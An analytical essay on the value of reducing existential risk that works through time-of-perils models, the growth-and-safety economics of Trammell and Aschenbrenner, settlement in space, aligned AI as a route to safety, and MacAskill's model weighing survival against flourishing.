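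V_safe = v(1 − r₁)/r₁.

According to Thorstad, a relative cut f in this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe.

The first term is the extra value expected during the perilous period, and it can never exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. The cut lowers this century's risk by f × r, but humanity must still survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which has probability (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹.

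Thorstad calculates this for a 10% relative cut in risk when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century. The column for one century, which he leaves out, comes from the same formula.

| Post-peril risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

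With two perilous centuries and a risk of 0.1% afterwards, the cut is worth 16v. (One sentence in the paper gives 160v, but the formula and Thorstad's table give 16v.) With fifty perilous centuries, the cut is worth 0.1v, the same as in the simple model, even if the world afterwards would be extremely safe.

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, she has a 64% chance of surviving to enjoy a long and happy life, and should spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, her chance of surviving is about one in 10³⁵, and he thinks she would do better to make her remaining days as happy as possible than to lower the risk of dying today.

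She would have a better option if she could end the danger early, and so would humanity in this model. If the risk is 20% per century for fifty centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the whole future is worth about 4v. If the danger ended after this century instead, the future would be worth 800v. A discovery that shortened a long time of perils could therefore be worth hundreds of centuries, even where a 10% cut in this century's risk may be nearly worthless.

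Whether a higher risk makes a relative cut more valuable depends on how high the risk already is and how long the perilous period lasts. The formula's second term contains r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which rises with r until r = 1/N and then falls. A relative cut is therefore worth most when the risk per century is about 50% for a perilous period of two centuries, 20% for five, and 2% for fifty. Suppose the post-peril risk is 0.1% and the risk during the period rises from 2% to 20%. If the period lasts two centuries, the value of a 10% relative cut rises from 2v to 16v. If it lasts fifty, the value falls from 0.8v to 0.1v. An absolute cut always loses value as r rises, unless the danger ends with this century.

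Reducing risk can remain valuable even if the danger lasts quite a long time. In one of Sittler's examples, the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and then drops to 0.1% per century. Halving this century's risk would add almost twenty centuries to humanity's expected future.

### Years instead of centuries

Each of these models treats the century as its smallest unit, so none can describe a law that lasts five years. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years. Risk and value can vary from year to year, and the expected value of the future is the sum, over all years, of the probability of surviving that year multiplied by that year's value. An action has a persistence, the number of years for which it lowers the risk. A law that a new government repeals might have a persistence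 of five years, and an asteroid shield in space might last for thousands.

In one worked example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for the next hundred years, or 20% over the century. It then falls to 0.01% a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. As a check, Δp is about 0.56 percentage points and V, the expected future, is about 5,100 years, so Δp × V is between 28 and 29 years. If the universe went on indefinitely, the same action would be worth about 45 years.

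The report then compares twenty scenarios, combining four paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, follow a time of perils, decay gradually, or pass through two "great filters", dangerous periods with safer times after each. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a cap. The table gives the value, in years of the present world, of lowering the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years.

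| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.007 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decay | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The figure in the top left corner is the simple model's result. Removing one part in 10,000 of the risk for five years is worth one part in 10,000 of five years, or a little over four hours. So the limit of one century in Ord's model comes from the assumption that an action works for exactly one century. A programme that lapses after five years could not be worth more than five years, even if it removed all the risk while it lasted.

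The paths of risk and value reinforce each other. With constant value, a time of perils makes the action about eighteen times as valuable as constant risk does. With cubic growth, it makes the action more than 100,000 times as valuable, because humanity is then likely enough to reach the centuries in which most of the value lies. A second great filter removes only about 18 to 19% of the value in most columns. Gradually decaying risk gives nearly the same value as constant risk under the report's default settings, though Muñoz Morán warns that the results for decaying risk can be misleading.

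Making an action's effect last longer adds the most value when the effect would otherwise be brief. In the time of perils scenario with constant value, extending the effect from five years to fifty makes the action ten times as valuable, but extending it from fifty to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, because the perilous period ends within that time and leaves much less risk to remove. Muñoz Morán doubts that large cuts in risk often last more than fifty years, because politics and technology change, and because someone else might have taken the same step a few years later. Even below that limit, the report's values range from 0.0001 to 546,000 years, a ratio of more than five billion to one.

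The defaults can also hide important assumptions. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of the report, a commenter objected to the risk of 0.01% a year that remains after the time of perils, because it gives humanity only about a one in 10⁴³ chance of surviving another million years. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of reaching three million, which is hard to believe. Muñoz Morán agreed that a much lower rate might be more realistic, but pointed out that the default means a 99% chance of surviving each century, which others could find optimistic.

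The report proves that the value of reducing risk is finite in all twenty scenarios, provided that the risk doesn't fall to zero. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which summarises the results, infers that a tiny credence in one scenario won't overshadow all the others. This doesn't follow, because a large finite value can dominate even at a small probability, much as an infinite value would at any probability. For example, the time of perils with cubic growth would contribute about 55 years of value at a probability of one in 1,000, while the time of perils with constant value would contribute less than a hundredth of a year even if it were almost certain.

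Another comment in the same discussion describes an extreme case of uncertainty, in which the risk per century never changes but we know nothing about it, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The probability of extinction this century is then one half, far higher than in Thorstad's pessimistic case. Surviving would be evidence that the rate is low, so the probability would drop to one third for the next century, then one quarter for the one after. The chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1), so humanity has about a one in a million chance of lasting a million centuries. The expected number of centuries humanity survives is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. Nearly all of it comes from the small share of cases where the true rate is close to zero.

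## Will the risk fall once humanity has got through the coming decades?

Whether humanity has a long future depends on how fast the hazard rate falls, because even small risks add up. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% this century. If it halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never suffering one. If it fell more slowly, to half its initial level in the second century, a third in the third and so on, catastrophe would eventually be certain, though humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting 10,000 centuries. If it stayed at 20%, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting even 100 centuries.

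Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Natural risk is already low enough to allow this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity, or roughly 0.01% per century. Most of the danger comes from what people do, so a time of perils can end only if human affairs change. The main candidates for that change are wisdom, wealth, settlement beyond Earth and advanced AI.

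### Wisdom and better institutions

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity had become powerful before it became wise. He imagined this happening on many planets, where some civilisations learn to limit their inventions and others destroy themselves. Ord takes up the idea by treating humanity as a single young agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Humanity as a whole could become more patient even if the average person did not, because institutions can hold people to plans they would otherwise drop.

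In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that the trends we know of are far too weak to cut the risk from 20% to 0.01% per century, a 2,000-fold fall. He argues that political unity could not come close to producing it. If all countries merged into one world state, a country with 5% of the world's population would have only twenty times as many people to protect. For India and China, with more than 15% each, the increase would be less than sevenfold, though most countries are far smaller and would see a larger one. As for patience, some countries have set up commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and such changes have drawn more attention to climate risks. But Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

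The twentyfold figure applies to how much a government has at stake, not how far the risk can fall. A treaty that actually abolished a class of weapons would remove nearly all the risk from them, even if nobody cared twenty times as much as before. Voters don't have to care about the year 3000 either, since cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million people who are alive today. But institutions would have to succeed against every new danger, century after century, and Thorstad is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explains in any detail why we should expect that. Better institutions are therefore a good reason to expect less risk than now but a weak reason to expect almost none, since even a twentyfold fall would leave the risk at 1% per century.

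### Growth that makes safety affordable

People usually spend more on staying alive as they grow richer, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while the life they would lose is worth more to them. Some economists think whole societies treat pollution in a similar way, polluting more as they industrialise and cleaning up once they are rich. Economists call this rise and fall the environmental Kuznets curve.

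Aschenbrenner (2019), in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied the idea to existential risk. In his model the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × Cᵋ × H⁻ᵝ,

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety (anything from laboratory protection to arms treaties), and δ̄ is a constant. If consumption and safety both double, the risk changes by a factor of 2 to the power ε − β. When β is larger than ε, the risk falls as the economy grows, even if society never becomes more careful. When ε is moderately larger, the risk can rise at first and then fall, once people are rich enough to move many more workers and scientists into safety. When ε is much larger and research quickly gets harder, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

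Thorstad complains that consumption is the wrong culprit. Pessimists worry most about AI and engineered pandemics, and these risks grow with technology, not with how much people consume. The 2024 version largely meets this complaint by making technology the source of risk:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × Aᵅ × xᵝ.

Here A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction of that maximum it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving x cuts the risk to a quarter.

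Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if two conditions hold. First, β must be larger than α. A society could then lower the risk by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety. If β is not larger than α, the society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink to nothing, which would also destroy civilisation.

The second condition is that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, at a rate economists measure with a number γ. A 1% rise in consumption adds to welfare in proportion to C¹⁻ᵞ, so if γ is 1.5, consumption has to quadruple before a further 1% is worth half as much. An ideal planner would set x so that the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the harm from the extra risk. That harm is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future.

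- If γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so the value of the future levels off. The benefit of consuming more keeps shrinking, and the planner makes the risk shrink with it, fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting.
- If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.
- If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consuming more. The risk settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is again certain in the end.

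Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put γ above 1. The result holds at any discount rate, so it doesn't depend on the planner caring much about distant generations.

They illustrate the model with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year, and a risk today of about 0.1% a year. In this example, the risk rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. This isn't a forecast, since they chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see. But it shows that the decline could be slow, with the risk halving only about every 170 years in the long run. The risk is about 14% over the next hundred years and about 25% over all later centuries together.

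### Would faster growth make humanity safer?

Faster growth lowers the total risk in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of a sudden leap that puts the world ten years ahead. The annual risk goes up at once, but humanity skips ten years of danger, and its chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

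Stopping growth altogether would eventually lead to human extinction. If technology stayed where it is and the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting another 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, it might be better to stop growing the economy. In this model, that can't be right over the very long run, because any constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. But the commenter has a point about people alive now. In the example above, the risk over the next fifty years is about 7% with growth and about 5% without it, although stopping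 growth would also leave people poorer.

The argument is weaker if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where any ball might be a technology that destroys us. If each draw carries the same risk whenever it happens, drawing faster changes the date of a catastrophe but not its probability. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, and policy does not respond, faster growth raises the total risk.

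Policy can offset this, because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are at work, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore treat the effect of speed on this kind of risk as ambiguous.

In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner now look for the growth rate that minimises risk, and find that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage reproduced in the business essay *Strategy* (2026) explains that this rate can be finite, because growth shortens the period of danger from existing technology but can add to the danger from new experiments. So even someone who cares only about survival could want growth to be faster or slower than it is.

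### Who would pay for the safety?

All of this assumes a single planner who acts for everyone. Thorstad points out that safety is a global public good. Each country bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do too little and hope that others do more.

If the world consisted of twenty equal countries, each counting only the losses to its own citizens, then with the same settings as before they would make no sacrifices for about 130 years. The risk would peak at about 1.6% a year instead of 0.18%, and although it would still fall eventually, it would probably do so too late. Humanity's chance of survival would drop from 65% to about 2%.

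Bad policy can also reverse the effect of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, however rich the world is. If technology advances fast enough, it outpaces them, and the probability of survival falls to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise concludes that the world needs stronger safeguards against irreversible harm from advanced AI.

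Thorstad adds that money can't always buy safety, because safety technology may be dangerous. Eliminating the risk of a large asteroid impact requires a way to deflect asteroids, but people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. In the 2024 model, sacrifices always produce enough safety as long as β is larger than α, so a critic can restate this objection as a doubt about β.

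Actual behaviour gives the growth argument modest support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic models in which societies put more and more weight on safety as they grow richer, and says these models seem consistent with the data. Three hundred years ago hardly anyone had thought of a man-made existential catastrophe. By 2020, on Ord's estimate, the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on preventing one. The trend is in the right direction, but the sum is tiny for a world economy of many trillions of dollars.

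### Settlement beyond Earth

A species that lives on several planets can survive the loss of one. Sagan thought every civilisation would have to travel into space to survive, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that settling space is the only way to survive in the long term.

The protection a second planet offers depends on disasters striking each planet independently. If each planet has a 1% chance per century of a local disaster that kills everyone on it, such as an asteroid impact, the chance of losing two self-sufficient planets in the same century is 0.01%. But if there is also a 15% chance per century of a disaster that spreads from one planet to the other and kills everyone, a second planet reduces the total risk only from about 15.9% to 15.0%.

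For a pessimist, nearly all the risk comes from threats that could spread between planets. Ord puts natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and total risk at one in six. Thorstad questions whether an AI that had taken over the Earth would be unable to deal with a few Martian colonists, or whether the makers of a deadly pathogen would be unable to get it to Mars.

Distance would help more if people settled around different stars. If nothing travels faster than light, people many light years apart could have years to prepare for a danger that began elsewhere. Thorstad accepts this, but expects settlement on that scale to take many millennia. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting another 5,000 years. Settlement could therefore help to keep risk low after the perils have ended in some other way, but it's unlikely to end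 them. Some writers think it would add to the danger by giving people new reasons and means to fight.

### Advanced AI

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the questions this raises are too difficult to address in one paper. That is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap, because many of the people who worry most about existential risk expect safety to come from AI.

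Rethink Priorities reconstructs their case in a separate report. Suppose that people build very capable AI that is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what humanity would want. It would not itself be a threat, and it could help detect new pathogens, develop vaccines, police treaties and settle other planets. It might also answer Thorstad's doubt that any institution could last for millions of years, since people can copy software exactly and check the copies for errors, while human institutions tend to drift.

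The report breaks the full case down into 18 premises and suggests that a low credence in it is reasonable. If the premises were independent and each had a 90% probability, the probability that all were true would be 15%. At 75% each, it would be about 0.6%. But the premises aren't independent, and the report grants that some may not be necessary. Several also concern matters other than whether the risk will fall, such as whether AI is a serious danger now or whether animal suffering will make the future bad, so someone could reject the full case and still think it quite likely that aligned AI would make humanity much safer.

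The premises about safety alone are demanding. AI would have to be able to solve every other existential risk, people would have to use it for that, and the solutions would have to last. AI might make the world richer without making it much safer. It might also advance bioengineering and other dangerous research faster than anyone could build defences, or get humanity through this dangerous period but not a later one.

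AI might end the time of perils, but in Ord's estimates it is also the largest risk during that time. Even an AI that people can control could do permanent harm. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about the 2025 growth paper, discusses the danger of a global regime that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Such a regime might be very good at preventing engineered pandemics. But an inescapable dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe, so the hazard rate would be low only after a catastrophe had already happened.

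The same article presents the growth paper under the heading "Why faster may be safer". In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their basic result covers only a balanced speed-up of everything that affects risk, not a speed-up of some technologies and not others. So someone who wants faster AI on these grounds has to show that it would bring protection forward at least as much as danger. They also say they are not arguing against regulation, since one of the main ways growth makes humanity safer is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

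### Why the danger might last

Thorstad expects the danger to last because later technology will be more powerful still, and learning to handle old dangers isn't enough if new ones keep arriving. If every century had a 20% chance of producing an invention that destroys us before we learn to control it, humanity could completely master nuclear weapons and engineered viruses and still face a 20% risk in the following century. The danger would end only if people stopped inventing, ran out of dangerous things to invent, or found a way to recognise them in advance.

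The risk could also rise without new inventions, as existing ones become cheaper. If a million people had the means to end civilisation, and each had a one in a million chance per century of using them, the risk would be about 63% per century. With ten million such people, catastrophe would be almost certain. Better defences could prevent this, but they would have to keep improving as the means became cheaper.

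Anyone who puts the present risk at 20% per century believes that it has risen enormously within a few generations, from a natural level of around 0.01%. A rate that has changed so much once could change again, and it would be strange to be sure that it will stay at 20% for thousands of years. This doesn't make a fall likely, because technology is an obvious cause of the rise, and a fall would need a cause too. Economic growth could lower the risk if countries cooperate, and aligned AI could lower it faster if people manage to build it. Together, these possibilities make it very hard to justify near-certainty that the danger will persist, though neither is strong enough to justify confidence that it will soon be over.

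### When nobody knows the later risk

In an earlier example, a 10% credence in a safer future was enough to make getting through this century far more valuable. Even 1% can be enough. Suppose we are 99% sure that the later risk will be 20% per century, which makes getting through this century worth 5v, and give the remaining 1% to a later risk of 0.01%, which would make it worth 10,000v. The expected worth is

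0.99 × 5v + 0.01 × 10,000v = 104.95v.

That is about 21 times as much as if we were certain the risk was 20%, so any absolute reduction in risk is also worth about 21 times as much.

The expected length of the future is the average of its possible lengths. In 99 cases out of 100 humanity lasts about five centuries on average, and in the remaining case it lasts 10,000 on average, so the expected length is about 105 centuries. Averaging the rates first would give 19.8%, a rate that no possible future has, and a worth of only 5.05v.

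| Credence in a later risk of 0.01% | Worth of a one-point cut now | Compared with certainty of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05v | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.15v | 3 times |
| 1% | 1.05v | 21 times |
| 10% | 10v | 201 times |
| 50% | 50v | about 1,000 times |

A credence of one in 2,000 in a time of perils is enough to double the value, so Thorstad can't justify leaving it out of the calculation just by showing that it is unlikely. He can still say that a one-point cut worth about one present century, as in the 1% row, is far from astronomically valuable. Whether we should act on such small credences at all is a separate question.

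The figure of 21 also depends on how far the risk falls and how soon. If the lower rate were 1% per century instead of 0.01%, the cut would be worth only 1.2 times as much as it would if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. If the rate fell to 0.01% only after ten centuries at 20%, the cut would be worth just under four times as much. And if a world heading for safety would take most precautions anyway, the money may buy a smaller cut there. If it bought only a tenth of the cut in that case, the figure would fall from 21 to about three.

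People who live through later centuries can learn from having survived them. If they begin with the same credences of 1% and 99%, each century they survive multiplies the odds in favour of the low rate by 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25.

| Centuries survived after this one | Credence in the 0.01% rate | Estimated risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 9% | 18.3% |
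| 20 | 47% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.04% |

The estimated risk falls the longer humanity survives, even though the true rate never changes, because long survival is much more likely if the rate was low from the start.

We would learn little from surviving this century about whether the risk will fall afterwards. Suppose two people agree that the risk until 2100 is 20%, but one expects the danger to end then and the other expects it to last. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not favour either view. For now, they would have to look at other evidence, such as whether defences against engineered pandemics are improving faster than the means of causing them.

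## Is it better to make survival likelier or to make the surviving future better?

Even if the danger ends, humanity's long future could go badly. One can try to make survival more likely or to make life better in the centuries that follow. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that altruists who care about the long-run future have concentrated on survival, and that improving the future if we survive deserves roughly as much of their effort.

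### The value of the future as a product

He and Trammell set out the model in Forethought's *Supplement*, a companion to the essays from the research organisation behind them. They give extinction a value of 0. They give a value of 1 to the "best feasible future", one so good that only about one in 10,000 possible futures would beat it. Surviving, S, is the probability that nothing this century condemns humanity to a future worth almost nothing. Flourishing, F, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Then

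expected value of the future = S × F.

This is close to the earlier formula Δp × V. Cutting risk raises S, and F is V as a fraction of the best feasible future. If S rises by ΔS, the future gains F × ΔS, and if F rises by ΔF, it gains S × ΔF. Improving either factor is therefore worth more when the other is high. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points of value if F is 10%, and 0.5 points if F is 50%. One more point of flourishing adds 0.8 points if S is 80%, but only 0.2 if S is 20%. A low chance of survival is thus a reason to spend less on improving what might follow.

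"Surviving" here means avoiding a future worth almost nothing, defined as one whose value is within 0.001 of zero. A civilisation permanently stuck at 5% of its potential would therefore count as surviving, and so would one whose future was full of suffering. But if AI systems with worthless goals took permanent control, humanity would not have survived in this sense, even if some people were still alive.

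MacAskill illustrates the model with figures close to his own views, an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which make the future worth 8% of the best feasible one. Ending all near-term risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Perfecting the surviving future would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending all the risk, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

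The first four rows of the table use figures from the essays and the supplement. The last row describes someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks survivors would do fairly well.

| S | F | Gain from ending all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
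| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

Perfecting the future would gain more than ending the risk if S is larger than F, and less if F is larger. Risk after this century doesn't affect the comparison, because it reduces the value of both kinds of work by the same factor.

All of this assumes an impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, most of those 72 points have no value, and MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people now alive generally favour work on survival.

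### What the next billion dollars would buy

Nobody can end all risk or perfect the future, so the government can't use these totals to decide how to spend its $1 billion. Suppose spending it on pandemic defences would cut extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points. If F is 10%, this adds one millionth of the value of the best feasible future. A programme for improving the future would add the same value by raising F by 0.000125 percentage points, one-eighth of the change in S. The programme therefore starts with an advantage of eight to one, rather than the 36 to one implied by the totals. It has this advantage only if the money can raise F at all.

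If we measure the changes as proportions, the advantage disappears. Raising either S or F by 1% of its current level makes the whole future 1% more valuable. S can grow by at most a quarter, from 80% to 100%, while F can grow tenfold, from 10% to 100%. That difference matters only for very large improvements, and a billion dollars won't bring either one near its limit.

MacAskill and Trammell therefore also ask how neglected each problem is and how easily people can make progress on it. Forethought's rough guesses are that the shortfall in flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk to survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times as hard to reduce. Multiplying these figures would put flourishing 10 to 1,000 times ahead. The supplement claims only that flourishing has at least comparable priority. That caution seems right, because the estimate of tractability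 is the least certain of the three, and the true value could be close to zero if nobody finds a programme that works.

The claim about neglect relies on the fact that most people badly want to stay alive, while few worry that their distant descendants will make a subtle moral mistake. Forethought estimates that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Readers questioned this in the forum discussion *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which followed MacAskill's announcement of the essays. One pointed out that people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, which will kill nearly all of them. Another noted that a single overconfident AI company could endanger everyone, however careful its rivals were. These are good reasons to doubt that society will protect itself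 without help, but they don't show that flourishing gets much attention.

Proposals for improving F include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, agreeing on who may claim resources in space, putting expiry dates on early global agreements, and choosing which values to build into AI systems. Work on some of these could start small. For example, rules for mining asteroids might set precedents for other solar systems. Forethought adds that work to prevent an AI takeover also looked hopeless until people spent years on it. That is encouraging, though we are more likely to remember fields that grew than those that failed.

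Some work, such as preventing nuclear war, could both make survival likelier and improve the surviving future. A nuclear war might destroy many of the leading democracies without causing extinction, and MacAskill expects the world that recovered to be less democratic.

### Would a rescued world have a worse future?

Simply multiplying S and F assumes they are independent, but a world that narrowly avoids catastrophe may be badly run in other ways. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%.

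Suppose we then learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Such catastrophes are nineteen times as likely in the badly run world, so the probability that we live there is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%. The expected value of the future we saved is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%,

about a fifth of the 10% we would have assumed. Ending all the risk would gain 0.38 points instead of two.

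This discount depends on how a programme reduces the risk. It applies in full if the programme removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds, because the programme then mostly saves the badly run one. If the programme instead removes one percentage point of risk in each world, it is equally likely to save either, and the future it saves is worth 10% on average.

The correlation could also be negative. A participant in the discussion argued that competition has driven much of human progress as well as the risk from AI. A world under a single ruler might then be safer but worse. MacAskill doubted that competition would bring the same benefits once AI had transformed the economy, but said he felt torn about centralised power.

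Preventing extinction may also matter less to the long-run future than it seems to, because another civilisation might take humanity's place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived, and gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. If the replacements would do as well as humans, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less to the long-run future, though this would not reduce the harm to the 8 billion people who would die.

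### Why survivors might fall far short

MacAskill's estimate of F seems very low for a world that has avoided disaster. He and Fin Moorhouse argue that even a "common-sense utopia" could miss most of the value within humanity's reach. In this imagined world, a hundred billion people are free and very happy, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

One reason is that serious moral failures can look normal. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, cruel punishment or the subjugation of women, and many saw nothing wrong with them. Today humans kill over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering caused by factory farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

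A rich and peaceful society could make similar mistakes on a larger scale. It might treat conscious computer programs as property. It might fill the world with blissful beings who have no friendships and understand nothing, which would be a terrible waste unless pleasant experience is all that matters, in which case it would be a great success. Or it might let whoever arrives first claim the rest of the galaxy, leaving most of the galaxy's resources with people who have no good use for them.

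If value depends on many things going right together, a single failure can ruin an otherwise excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so their product averages (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Only one future in a thousand exceeds 48%. If 48% is the best we can realistically hope for, the average future is worth about 6.5% of that.

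Nearly all of this shortfall comes from how the factors combine. If value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, the average future would be worth about 58% of a one-in-a-thousand future. If value were still their product but all five rose and fell together, perhaps because good institutions improved everything at once, the figure would be about 17%. Health and freedom may well multiply each other's value, but it's less obvious that a happy civilisation would be nearly worthless if it lacked diversity.

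### Will anyone aim at the best future?

A small target is easy enough to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to. So MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask whether future people would discover what is best and try to bring it about.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that today's moral agreement will last. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, those who care only about pleasure and those who care about achievement will want very different things. AI advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but someone who wants support for a particular religion may not ask whether that religion is true. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people unselfish. They roughly calculate that the world's billionaires give away about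 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year.

They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works less well if several groups want every galaxy for incompatible purposes, or if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values.

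These possibilities changed MacAskill's mind. He first put the expected value of the surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be, then closer to 10%, and finally between 5% and 10%.

### Is so much value really out of reach?

In this model, a future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. A low F therefore implies that we should prefer some very dangerous gambles to guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. Many people would consider a guaranteed common-sense utopia far better than a gamble with a 60% chance of something greater and a 40% chance of extinction. If they are right, and survivors are likely to build such a utopia, F could be as high as S, and the scale argument for flourishing would no longer hold.

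MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that their view isn't intuitive. They defend it by asking how value grows with the resources a civilisation uses. If twice the resources can always produce twice the value, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value instead has an upper limit, humanity might get close to it with far fewer resources.

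But most versions of the limit are demanding too. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity adds so little that doubling our contribution still roughly doubles its value. If it applies only to humanity's own contribution, and we count good and bad things separately, then suffering on the scale of one star system among 10²² could spoil an otherwise excellent future. A common-sense utopia comes close to the best only if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. That version strangely implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happiness to cancel it, would become great if one small utopia were added.

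This is a serious problem for a relaxed view of the future, but the demanding views also have strange implications. If F rose from 10% to 20%, S could fall from 80% to 40% without lowering expected value. If the catastrophe were extinction, those 40 percentage points of extra risk would mean an expected 3.2 billion deaths among people alive today. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that an outcome can be better even if it would be wrong to gamble other people's lives on it. Still, someone who finds the trade absurd has a reason to doubt the numbers behind it.

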